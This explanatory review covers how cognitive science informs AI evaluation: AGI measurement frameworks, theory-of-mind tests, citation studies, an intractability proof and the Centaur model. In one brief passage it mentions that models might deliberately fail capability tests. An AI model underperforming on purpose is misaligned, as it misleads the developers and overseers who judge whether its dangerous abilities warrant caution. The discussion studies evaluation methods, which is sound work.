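Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people draw on what others have written and worked out. On this view, large models belong with writing, print and markets, and are not the kind of thing that could match a human or animal mind. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include Evans, take the same position.

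A library contains the work of thousands of minds and doesn't think like any of them. If a language model is more like a library than a person, it makes little sense to ask whether it reasons as a Finn or a Jordanian does. It would be more useful to ask whose writing went into it, whose is missing, and what happens to a society that relies on it. The comparison would also explain why models answer surveys so erratically. A person's answers are fairly consistent because they all come from one mind, whereas a model may draw on different writers each time.

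Guilbeault and colleagues still support comparing models with people, but they don't require the two to use the same process. They think models can reveal patterns in what large groups think and write, whether or not any individual thinks the way the model computes. They also acknowledge a tension in their view, because a model that measures a culture well also changes it. If millions of people write with the help of a model, the next survey will partly measure the model's influence.

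The library comparison is limited because libraries don't give advice, while developers now train models to answer in a consistent character and set them to work on long tasks with little supervision. The theory also leaves room for some of the aims it seems to dismiss. A physician could still want a tool that allocates kidneys by her own rules, and the tool wouldn't have to be a mind to follow them. The argument is strongest against the broader aim of building one system that matches "the human mind", and psychology's narrow samples are another reason to doubt that aim.

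### Fitting a culture without endorsing all of it

Even with a perfect measure of culture, developers would face a conflict. Two of the ten questions behind Tao and colleagues' map ask whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and a model moves closer to some countries on the map by condemning both. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models they tested, would not answer the question about homosexuality when told to respond as a Libyan. The refusal counts as missing data on the map, though many people would consider it good behaviour.

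The problem is less obvious in health advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o read about a friend who seemed depressed and rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The average rating was 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. Where the friend lived, China or the United States, made no significant difference, so the lower rating is hard to defend as a better fit with attitudes in China. A person writing in Chinese about a friend in Chicago would also have got the weaker recommendation, even though the friend's need for help doesn't depend on the language of the message.

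Part of the conflict goes away once developers separate knowing a norm from adopting it. A model can accurately report what most Jordanians tell pollsters about homosexuality, or help a user write to his grandfather in terms his grandfather will respect, without telling the user how to live. A gay teenager in Amman who asks for advice needs a system that can anticipate how his family is likely to react, but majority opinion in his country is no guide to what he should do. Every culture has people who disagree with its majority, and they may have the most reason to consult an AI system in private.

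The rest of the conflict remains, because a system that doesn't adopt local norms still applies somebody's. If its defaults are close to Finnish norms, a religious user in Ghana may reasonably ask why a foreign company's idea of tolerance should shape the advice her children get. Letting her community decide helps only if its members agree, and the people who speak for it may be the ones its norms favour. Balinese women, for example, could not take part in the cockfights. Geertz explained what the betting meant to the men, but that doesn't settle whether they were right to exclude the women. If one of those women asked an AI system for advice about it, the advice would have to reflect some view on that question.

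## The case for using cognitive science to test AI, not to design it

Researchers can find out how an AI system behaves without first deciding how it ought to think. Psychologists have long studied babies and animals, who can't describe their thoughts, by changing one thing at a time and watching what they do. Some researchers believe this experience is the most useful thing cognitive science can offer AI. Engineers can build systems in whatever way works, and researchers can use psychologists' methods to find out what those systems can do and where they fail.

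### Methods before findings

Andrew Lampinen, who came to AI research from cognitive science, takes this view in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. He thinks building on what is known about the brain hasn't generally been the most effective way to improve AI. His training has helped him more with designing experiments, ruling out rival explanations and finding patterns that an overall accuracy score hides.

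His main example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a user shows a model three customer complaints labelled "urgent" or "can wait", it will usually label a fourth sensibly, although its internal connections haven't changed. Researchers had previously trained systems specifically to do this, supplying several examples of each category at every step and shuffling the labels for each new task so that memorised answers were useless. Language models learned to do it from ordinary text, which nobody had arranged that way.

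Stephanie Chan, a colleague of Lampinen's with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suspected that two properties of text were responsible. One is Zipf's law, which relates how often a word appears to its rank in a list from the commonest word to the rarest:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α, where α is about 1

The hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one, and most words are rare. Rare words also tend to cluster, a property called burstiness. A reader who meets "axolotl" in an article will probably meet it again within a page, but may then not see it for years. A learner comes across too many rare words to memorise them all easily, but the text around a rare word often helps the learner interpret it.

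Chan trained new models on datasets in which she varied these properties, and found that the two were enough to produce in-context learning. The models best balanced memorising common items with learning new ones when α was about 1, as it is in almost all natural languages. Researchers could not have established this by observing finished language models, because ordinary text always has both properties. The experiment shows what was sufficient in the models Chan trained, and it is reasonable to infer that large language models acquired the ability for the same reason.

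Lampinen describes this as a kind of rational analysis, which explains behaviour as a sensible adaptation to an environment. A language model's environment is its training data. Zipf's law is a finding from linguistics, so methods and findings are not entirely separate here. But it is a finding about text, and Chan could use it without a theory of how people learn words.

Lampinen doesn't rule out using psychological ideas in design either. People learn a great deal from explanations, so he and his colleagues tested whether explanations would also help reinforcement-learning programs with tasks that were very hard to learn from rewards alone. Programs that also learned to produce explanations of what was happening could learn the tasks. To check whether the programs were simply gaining from having more language to learn from, the researchers replaced the explanations with true but irrelevant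 statements, and the benefit disappeared.

He also recommends mixed models, a statistical method that psychologists use when measurements aren't independent. Suppose a researcher gives a language model 50 problems in 20 wordings each, and it gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If the model always gets all the wordings of a problem right or all of them wrong, the 1,000 answers amount to only 50 independent measurements, and the standard error is 6.5 points. Another model that scored 75% would look clearly better only with the smaller standard error.

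### Ten faculties and a human yardstick

The most ambitious plan for testing AI in this way concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, developed at Google DeepMind, that divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

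The framework measures what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues do not use this distinction because it describes mechanisms in the human brain that AI systems may not share. They would instead measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Likewise, a system that looked up sums in a table would get the same score as one that added the digits and carried, if both gave the same answers.

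Whether that is a weakness depends on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table. The other uses a formula from physics:

distance = ½ × g × time²

In their example, the table scores 83% on a test and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks understanding means performing well will prefer the table, while someone who thinks it depends on what is inside the system will prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time.

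Good tests of performance can still reveal some differences in method. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, but the formula gives about 31 metres. This is one reason for Burnell and colleagues' rules about tasks, which form the first stage of their three-stage protocol. Researchers should keep the tasks private, so that no system has seen the answers in training. They should aim each task at a specific ability, vary its format and difficulty, and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems have often failed at such tasks, including the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

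In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. In the third stage, researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives its cognitive profile.

The table shows invented profiles for two systems. If 1,000 adults took the tests, system A did better than 350 of them on metacognition.

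| Faculty | What it covers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | 60 | 54 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | 95 | 58 |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | 70 | 55 |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills | 30 | 52 |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | 98 | 60 |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 97 | 57 |
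| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | 35 | 53 |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching approach | 65 | 54 |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | 96 | 56 |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to people | 84 | 51 |
| Average | | 73 | 55 |

System A has a much higher average than System B, but it falls below the median person on learning and metacognition. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with at least some real tasks. For example, it might draft an excellent contract but fail to notice that it had guessed a clause. Only System B matches at least half the sample across the whole range of abilities, although it is unremarkable at all of them.

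One drawback of percentiles is that they depend on how much people differ. If human scores follow a bell curve around 80 points, a system that scores 85 beats 84% of people when the standard deviation is 5 points but only 60% when it is 20. Percentiles also depend on who is in the sample. Leaving out adults who didn't finish school makes the comparison harder for the system, and a sample that represents one country's adults won't represent another's. Psychology's reliance on a narrow range of societies could therefore affect these comparisons even when nobody is designing AI to copy human thought.

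Tools also change what a test measures. A system that can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge is no longer showing what it remembers, but a test that bans tools may reveal little about a product that always has them. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, and say that people should then have the same tools. They also want researchers to report how uncertain each score is, partly because a system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. Google has since announced a test of this kind of reliability, with 544 prompts, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026).

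Burnell and colleagues say that the link between the faculties they describe and real work still needs evidence. A profile of those faculties would show what a system can do, but that isn't enough to establish that the system is safe. Alignment also depends on what the system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and they treat these tendencies as something to test separately.

### What the contest produced

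DeepMind couldn't fill in such a profile when it published the framework, because several faculties lacked good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle that offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes of $25,000 each. The中 announcement by the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), says GAUGE measures whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty also acts on it by declining to answer. The researchers tested eight models, but the announcement gives no scores.

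A bet can reveal a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its behavior. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. If the model reports 60% confidence and answers anyway, it should expect to lose 0.6 points by that estimate. Either its stated confidence is inaccurate, or it isn't using that confidence to decide.

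In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a winner of the executive functions prize recounts considering bets like this before choosing strategy games. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote that it must finish what it had started, and kept building.

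That looks like a failure of flexibility, which is plausible given how simple the game is. But only five people tried the games, far fewer than DeepMind's protocol requires, though all five found even the harder set, the battle games, quite trivial. The designer also admits that his test doesn't resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the wording changes. The contest produced new ideas for tests, but turning them into measurements will take larger human samples and repeated checks. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* adds that commenters on the forum Hacker News accused another winning entry of being AI-generated, but it doesn't name the entry or offer evidence.

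### A score based on human differences

Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. One effort they cite, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, had already given progress toward AGI a numerical score. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know more facts, so the theory groups the two under acquired knowledge.

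Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models on ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' list differs from DeepMind's in some respects. For example, it includes speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it also depends on hardware.

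A single total is easier to report than a profile, but it hides the pattern that matters most here, which is that GPT-5 knows a lot but can't store anything new. A person with that combination would probably have a brain injury, but it's normal for a language model because its connections usually stay fixed after training. The total also depends on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally, and a score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work.

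The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and AI systems need not vary in the same way. If a model can have an enormous vocabulary without the other abilities that usually accompany it in people, a vocabulary test reveals much less about the model than about a person. The list is still useful as a checklist, provided researchers test each ability and don't infer one from another.

### What a false-belief test measures

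Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and believe, show how hard construct validity can be to establish. The usual test involves a false belief, as in this example. Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and then Leo moves them to a box. Where will Maya look first? Someone who keeps track of what Maya knows will say the drawer.

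Variations on this story are common in psychology books and on websites, so a language model may have learned that the character looks in the original location. Researchers can address this by changing a small detail so that the answer reverses. For example, if Maya watches Leo through a glass door, she will look in the box. They can also ask a control question about the original story, such as where the keys are now, to check whether the model followed the events at all.

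| How the model answers | Where will she look? (drawer) | She watched the move. Where will she look? (box) | Where are the keys now? (box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what Maya knows | Right | Right | Right |
| Repeats the usual ending | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Always names the keys' real location | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Misses that Leo moved them | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Three of the four methods pass the standard test, but only one gets all three questions right. The psychologist Tomer Ullman used changes of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023. In a familiar task, a character finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, so she wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she would believe it held chocolate.

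Michal Kosinski built such checks into a larger study published in 2024. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with one false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. If each story had two possible answers, a model that guessed would pass about one task in 256. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, while the older GPT-3.5 passed 20%.

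This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat a familiar ending. It doesn't show that the model worked out beliefs as a child does, or that it would keep track of them during a long conversation with someone who was upset. Both studies tested models that have long since been replaced, so neither measures current systems. The design is still useful because new models can be tested on new stories built in the same way.

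Many benchmarks lack basic safeguards. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. It also found that many benchmark developers claim to measure abilities such as reasoning without defining them in an agreed way. If researchers don't say what they mean by reasoning, nobody can check whether a puzzle requires it.

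### Whether human tests mean anything for machines

Some researchers think better controls won't make tests designed for people valid for AI. Tom Sühr and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) that psychologists calibrate such tests on a human population, so the scores have no established meaning for anything else. They want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI.

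A driving theory test, for example, has a few dozen questions, and examiners can infer something broader from the answers because the people who take it can already see, judge distances and recognise a pedestrian. A language model could answer every question correctly without being able to do any of those things, so the same score on the same test would not support the same inference.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives evidence that the problem is real. Models have shown apparently human moral preferences, such as saving more lives, but other researchers reversed many of those preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Small changes to a prompt's format have shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In a study by Sühr and colleagues, models agreed both that they were extroverts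 and that they were introverts.

Consistent answers to a personality questionnaire can't show that a language model has the trait being tested. Lin points out that even if a model reliably agreed with "I worry about the future", it might have nothing that the statement could describe. Human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that language models have either. On a causal account of validity that Lin discusses, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score.

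The objection has less force against tests of ability. If a system gets out of an unfamiliar maze, it has shown that it can, whatever it is made of, whereas a system that says it is anxious may only be repeating what people say. Researchers still need more evidence before they call success in the maze "planning", because the system might just be following the left-hand wall. They can check by adding a maze where that rule fails, which is the same kind of test as Maya's glass door.

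Wording and format affect people's performance too, as Burnell and colleagues note, so a test that is sensitive to format can still be useful, but researchers must use many formats and report how much the results vary. Lin also wants to keep psychological concepts, and suggests computational analogues that preserve a concept's role in a theory without assuming that machines and people work alike. An analogue of anxiety might be a tendency to choose the safer option after a warning, and researchers could check whether a warning about one task made a model more cautious about others.

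He also says that the evidence researchers need depends on the claim they want to make. Someone who uses a model to sort patients' comments by mood needs to show that it sorts them accurately. Someone who says the model itself has moods needs evidence about what the scores mean, and someone who claims that it simulates people must show that it reproduces human answers across different wordings. The hardest claim to support is that a model's processes explain how people think, because matching answers can't establish that. Fitting the evidence to the claim seems the best way to settle the dispute. Human tests are a good source of tasks, but researchers can't assume that a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, so they have to establish what it means for machines.

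### When a test hides an ability

A system can also have an ability and still fail a test for it. Developmental psychologists overlooked this possibility with babies. Jean Piaget saw that young babies don't search for a toy after someone hides it, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers measured how long babies looked at possible and impossible events. Babies who were too young to search looked longer when a hidden object seemed to have vanished, which suggests that they had expected it to be there. They may have failed Piaget's test because searching also requires a baby to plan and carry out a reach.

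Language models face similar extra demands. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities, such as having a model choose between two answers or produce its own. Models did worse when the method demanded more, and the drop was largest for smaller models. A test that makes every model write out its answer can therefore exaggerate the gap in knowledge between large and small models.

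A model's cautious answers can also hide an ability. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 stories about social blunders, such as a guest calling some curtains ugly without realising that the host has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether the speaker had known, GPT-4 often replied that it couldn't tell from the story, which counted as a failure. But when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't, GPT-4 answered correctly. It could draw the inference but often didn't commit to it. For a user who wants advice on an apology, this caution might matter just as much as an inability to draw the inference, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

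*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a score as the product of a model's capability and how well the test brings it out. A model with a capability of 90 scores 54 on a test that brings out 60% of what it can do, the same score as a model with a capability of 60 on a test that brings out 90%. Nobody can measure the two factors separately in this way, but the example shows why a score from a single prompt is unreliable. The piece also raises the possibility that models were failing its games on purpose. If models do this, a developer might release a system believing that it lacked a dangerous ability.

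Researchers guard against false success by making the task harder to pass without the ability being tested, and against false failure by removing every demand unrelated to that ability. A test of theory of mind might do both by using a new story and a changed version of it, with short sentences and a simple choice of answers.

### Testing ideas about a system's insides

Careful tests of behaviour narrow down the methods a system could be using, but they may not settle which one it uses. To find out, researchers can look at its internal activity. Chen and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to try to read a "world model", an internal structure that mirrors part of the world, from that activity. In the falling-object example, researchers would look for something that represents how distance grows with time.

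Finding such a structure doesn't show that the system uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, which show that an area is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. They get better evidence by disrupting the area and observing what changes. Lampinen reports that Chan and her collaborators later used interventions inspired by neuroscience to study the mechanisms of in-context learning. The researchers who moved internal activity from a sum into a question about months used the same logic.

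Lampinen also warns against trusting simplified versions of a network. Researchers often simplify a network to understand it, perhaps keeping only its strongest signals, and check that the simplified version gives the same answers as the original. He and his colleagues found that the two can agree on familiar kinds of data but differ systematically on new kinds. For example, a simplified version of a model that adds might match it on every two-digit sum but wrongly predict that it will fail on three-digit sums. Researchers therefore need to test the simplified version, as well as the model, on unfamiliar cases.

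Even an accurate account of the mechanism wouldn't settle every claim about understanding. Chen and colleagues note that some philosophers also require the right history, such as learning about a thing through contact with it, and others require conscious experience. An intervention can show that a model relies on an internal representation of what Maya knows, but someone who thinks understanding Maya involves imagining her surprise at the empty drawer would need a different kind of evidence.

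## Has AI research put task performance ahead of understanding the mind?

AI researchers can use psychologists' methods without telling psychologists anything new about people. Newell and Simon, however, hoped the General Problem Solver would help explain how students reasoned. Some researchers complain that AI researchers have mostly given up this aim and now build whatever scores well. Even if that is true, it isn't obviously a fault, since a company that sells translation software has no duty to explain how translators think.

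### What AI has taken and what it has given back

Mao and colleagues argue in their 2025 review that AI research has put task performance ahead of understanding the mind. Many of their examples are ideas that AI borrowed from the study of the mind and simplified. In people, one brain network directs attention deliberately and another redirects it when something unexpected happens, such as a loud noise. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation of how much each token should affect the processing of the others. Programs that recognise emotions can sort faces, voices and sentences into fine categories, but they don't model how an emotion arises.

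Some of the review's criticisms are too sweeping. For example, Mao and colleagues say that representing words as lists of numbers misses how meanings combine, but researchers later found that networks do represent "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differently.

Mao and colleagues compare fields by rating each one on how far cognitive science has influenced AI and on how useful AI has been to cognitive science.

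| Level | Influence of cognitive science on AI | Usefulness of AI to cognitive science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI methods draw on it | Researchers don't use AI for the field's questions |
| 1 | AI researchers mention its concepts or apply them loosely | AI helps with narrow tasks and barely affects theory |
| 2 | Some AI researchers build its principles into working models | AI contributes to exploratory studies |
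| 3 | Its ideas measurably improve performance in several areas of AI | AI makes new kinds of analysis possible, and leads to new hypotheses or better theories |
| 4 | Its ideas have reshaped the main research agendas in AI | AI is part of how researchers simulate, test and challenge theories |

They rate 19 fields, of which these eight best show the pattern.

| Field | Influence on AI | Usefulness of AI |
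|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, including learning from rewards | 4 | 1 |
| Perception | 4 | 1 |
| Memory | 3 | 1 |
| Attention | 3 | 1 |
| Emotion | 2 | 1 |
| Brain research | 2 | 2 |
| Meaning in language | 3 | 3 |
| Applications of linguistics, such as translation | 4 | 3 |
| Average of all 19 fields | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The first rating is higher than the second in 15 fields and equal in the other four. No field gets a 4 for the usefulness of AI, and only two, both in linguistics, get a 3. If the ratings are right, the study of the mind has been more useful to AI than AI has been to the study of the mind.

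These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, and other experts could easily disagree. Attention gets a 3, although almost every large language model depends on an attention mechanism. Someone else might give it a 4 if they think the mechanism came from psychology, or a 1 if they think only the name did. The two scales also measure different things, so the difference between a field's two ratings has no clear meaning.

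A further problem with the first scale is that an idea reaches level 3 by improving performance, so an accurate model of human forgetting that did not improve any AI system would stay at level 2. The review therefore uses performance to judge how well AI has absorbed cognitive science, even though it criticises AI research for overemphasising performance.

Mao and colleagues end with seven proposals. They want researchers to connect AI systems' outputs to cognitive models that people can interpret, and to ground words in perception and action. They also want AI that takes account of bodies and cultures, represents how individuals differ, combines the senses as fluidly as people do, and monitors its own confidence. The last proposal is to broaden AI ethics to cover how AI and human thinking change each other. They don't test whether following these proposals would produce better AI or better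 psychology.

### What language-model researchers cite

Citations provide less subjective evidence. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 25,843 papers from seven leading venues for AI and language research, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. They kept the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract. Of these, 1,006 cited at least one publication that a large database classed as psychology but not as computer science.

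About three-quarters of the language-model papers therefore cited no psychology. Many had no obvious reason to, since a paper on making training cheaper, for example, can be excellent without drawing on psychology.

The 1,006 papers cited 2,544 psychology publications, which Jiang and colleagues grouped into six areas. Researchers drew most on the area covering measurement and decision-making and the one covering the mechanisms of learning and creativity. Language came next, followed by social cognition. Education and mental health were far behind, perhaps because such research takes a long time and involves private information about students or patients. It also often appears at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the study left out.

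The most cited publications are revealing. The top two, by Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen, explain how to measure agreement between people who sort things into categories. Cohen's formula corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they give the same label to 90. They would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less reassuring than 90% agreement. AI researchers often need this formula because people label so much of their data. Four of the ten most cited publications are about this kind of measurement, and a researcher could cite all four without being interested in how people think.

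Dual-process theory was the most cited theory, with 434 citations. It distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Some AI researchers compare a language model's immediate answers to System 1 and add planning or step-by-step reasoning as a kind of System 2. They take ideas from psychology to improve performance, which fits the complaint in Mao and colleagues' review.

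Jiang and colleagues also asked experts to name well-known theories that language-model researchers had neglected. One was prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Another was self-determination theory, in which people stay motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

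### How borrowed theories go wrong

Jiang and colleagues examined how researchers use the idea of theory of mind and found four common mistakes. The first is to treat different abilities as one. In the story about Maya's keys, predicting where Maya will look requires working out what she believes. Now suppose she watches through a glass door as Leo moves the keys, and he doesn't notice her. She will look in the box, but Leo will expect her to look in the drawer. Working out what Leo expects requires reasoning about his belief about her belief, which psychologists treat as a separate and harder task. Some AI researchers count both tasks as "theory of mind" without distinguishing them.

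The second mistake is to rely on a few famous studies. Language-model papers often cite a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind and a 1985 study of autistic children. Researchers tracking a model's progress during training might learn more from Henry Wellman and David Liu's 2004 work, which identified a series of steps in how children's understanding develops.

Researchers also cite findings for claims those findings don't support. A brain scan may show which regions are active when someone thinks about another person's beliefs, but it can't show how the person scanned will behave at a party. The fourth mistake is that AI researchers often cite each other's summaries of psychology instead of the original studies. This helps spread the other mistakes, because a misreading can pass from paper to paper until it looks like common knowledge.

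The case study gives examples of these mistakes but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common each one is. A citation also doesn't show whether a researcher built a model around a source, disagreed with it or mentioned it to satisfy a reviewer. The count for dual-process theory is even less direct, because it includes every citation of any psychology publication that a language model classified, from its title and abstract, as being about the theory.

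Citations can also miss influence. A researcher who uses an attention mechanism will usually cite the engineers who developed it, not the psychologists who studied attention. The study also covers only how language-model papers use psychology, so it can't test Mao and colleagues' claim that AI has done little for cognitive science. It does show that most language-model papers at these venues engaged with psychology barely or not at all, and that much of the psychology they cited was about measurement.

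### AI as a tool for theories

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further. They think current AI is making the scientific understanding of cognition worse. In their view, people mistake systems that imitate human behaviour for systems that reveal something about the mind, and end up with an impoverished picture of themselves. They call such systems "decoys". In a talk that Neerlandistiek (2024) reported, Iris van Rooij used the word "Makeism" for the attempt to build models that mimic human intelligence.

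They want to return to an older use of AI, in which its concepts, proofs and simulations help cognitive scientists build theories. For example, someone might propose that shoppers choose the best possible combination from 30 items. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, and no shopper considers them all. Either the theory is wrong or it must explain how shoppers avoid most of the search. The calculation improves a theory of the mind without anyone having to build an artificial shopper.

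This use of AI is compatible with almost any view of how engineers should work. Van Rooij and colleagues also offer a proof of a much stronger claim, that creating a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable.

### The proof, premise by premise

The proof concerns an engineer who wants to learn a program for human-like behaviour from examples. The first premise is that she can describe every situation as a string of symbols of length n. For each situation s, a subset Bₛ of all possible behaviours B counts as human-like.

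The second premise gives her excellent data. She can sample examples of what people do from a distribution D, in which some situations and behaviours are more common than others, and use any learning method she likes.

The third premise sets a low target. She has to find a program, with a description no longer than some limit K, that does a little better than guessing:

probability of human-like behaviour ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

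If two out of ten possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε(n). This margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but only at a limited rate. Her method needs only a small chance of finding such a program, subject to a similar limit.

The fourth premise is that the engineer's method must work for every distribution D. Some distributions hide a pattern so well that finding it would solve an NP-hard problem. Nobody has found a method for solving any NP-hard problem that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, the engineer has no fast method that works for every D.

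Searching for a program can be very difficult because there are so many candidates. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible programs 100 bits long, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. A clever method can do far better on many problems, but according to the theorem, no method can do well enough on all of them.

The published objection is to the fourth premise. Human behaviour comes from one particular source, or at most a limited range of sources, and the proof does not show that this source is one of the hard ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the assumptions about data that are built into real learning systems.

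Assumptions about what form a rule takes can make it much easier to learn. Suppose a hospital records 60 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and an engineer wants to learn a physician's rule for offering a kidney. If the rule could depend on the facts in any way, examples of some of the 2⁶⁰ possible patients would reveal nothing about the rest. But if the engineer assumes that only three facts matter, there are 34,220 possible sets of three facts and 256 possible rules for each set, which makes fewer than nine million candidates. An ordinary computer can check that many.

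The objection succeeds against the conclusion that learning human-like behaviour is impossible in practice. Neerlandistiek describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and engineers routinely make such assumptions. van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has said what structure makes human behaviour as a whole learnable. Their result rules out a learning method guaranteed to work on any data. However, it concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it can't show that a particular system built for situations of limited complexity must be a decoy.

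Today's systems can't disprove the theorem either. The CogGym comparison found that language models predict people's answers much better than chance in many experiments, but a few hundred experiments cover only a tiny part of human behaviour.

### A model fitted to ten million choices

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, has become the main test case for whether predicting human behaviour well means understanding it. The researchers gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. Then they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices.

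The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. It predicted these people's choices better than the original Llama and, in nearly every experiment, better than the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It still did well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, and when they offered three options instead of the two in the training data. It also made good predictions in a type of logical reasoning task missing from its training data.

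Critics responded with their own experiments. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a short-term memory test in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. The digits stay in a language model's input, so it can look back at them, which people can't do. To explain human short-term memory, psychologists need a model that fails in the same places people do.

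In one test, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task description in Centaur's instructions with an order to choose option A. A person who understood the order would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept choosing answers that suited the original task. This suggests that it sometimes ignores the instructions and relies on patterns in the rest of the text.

Centaur's success with new participants still stands, but both experiments make it less likely that Centaur arrives at its choices the way people do. A model can predict choices in ordinary experiments from regularities that have little to do with how people choose, and fail when a researcher breaks those regularities.

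Some critics would object even if Centaur had passed. van Rooij and Guest list "prediction is not explanation" among the principles for not mistaking AI systems for theories. The table that predicted falling objects better than a formula, for example, did not explain why they fall as they do. Centaur has 70 billion adjustable connections, so a psychologist who wants to know why it predicts that someone will take a gamble has to study Centaur as well as the person.

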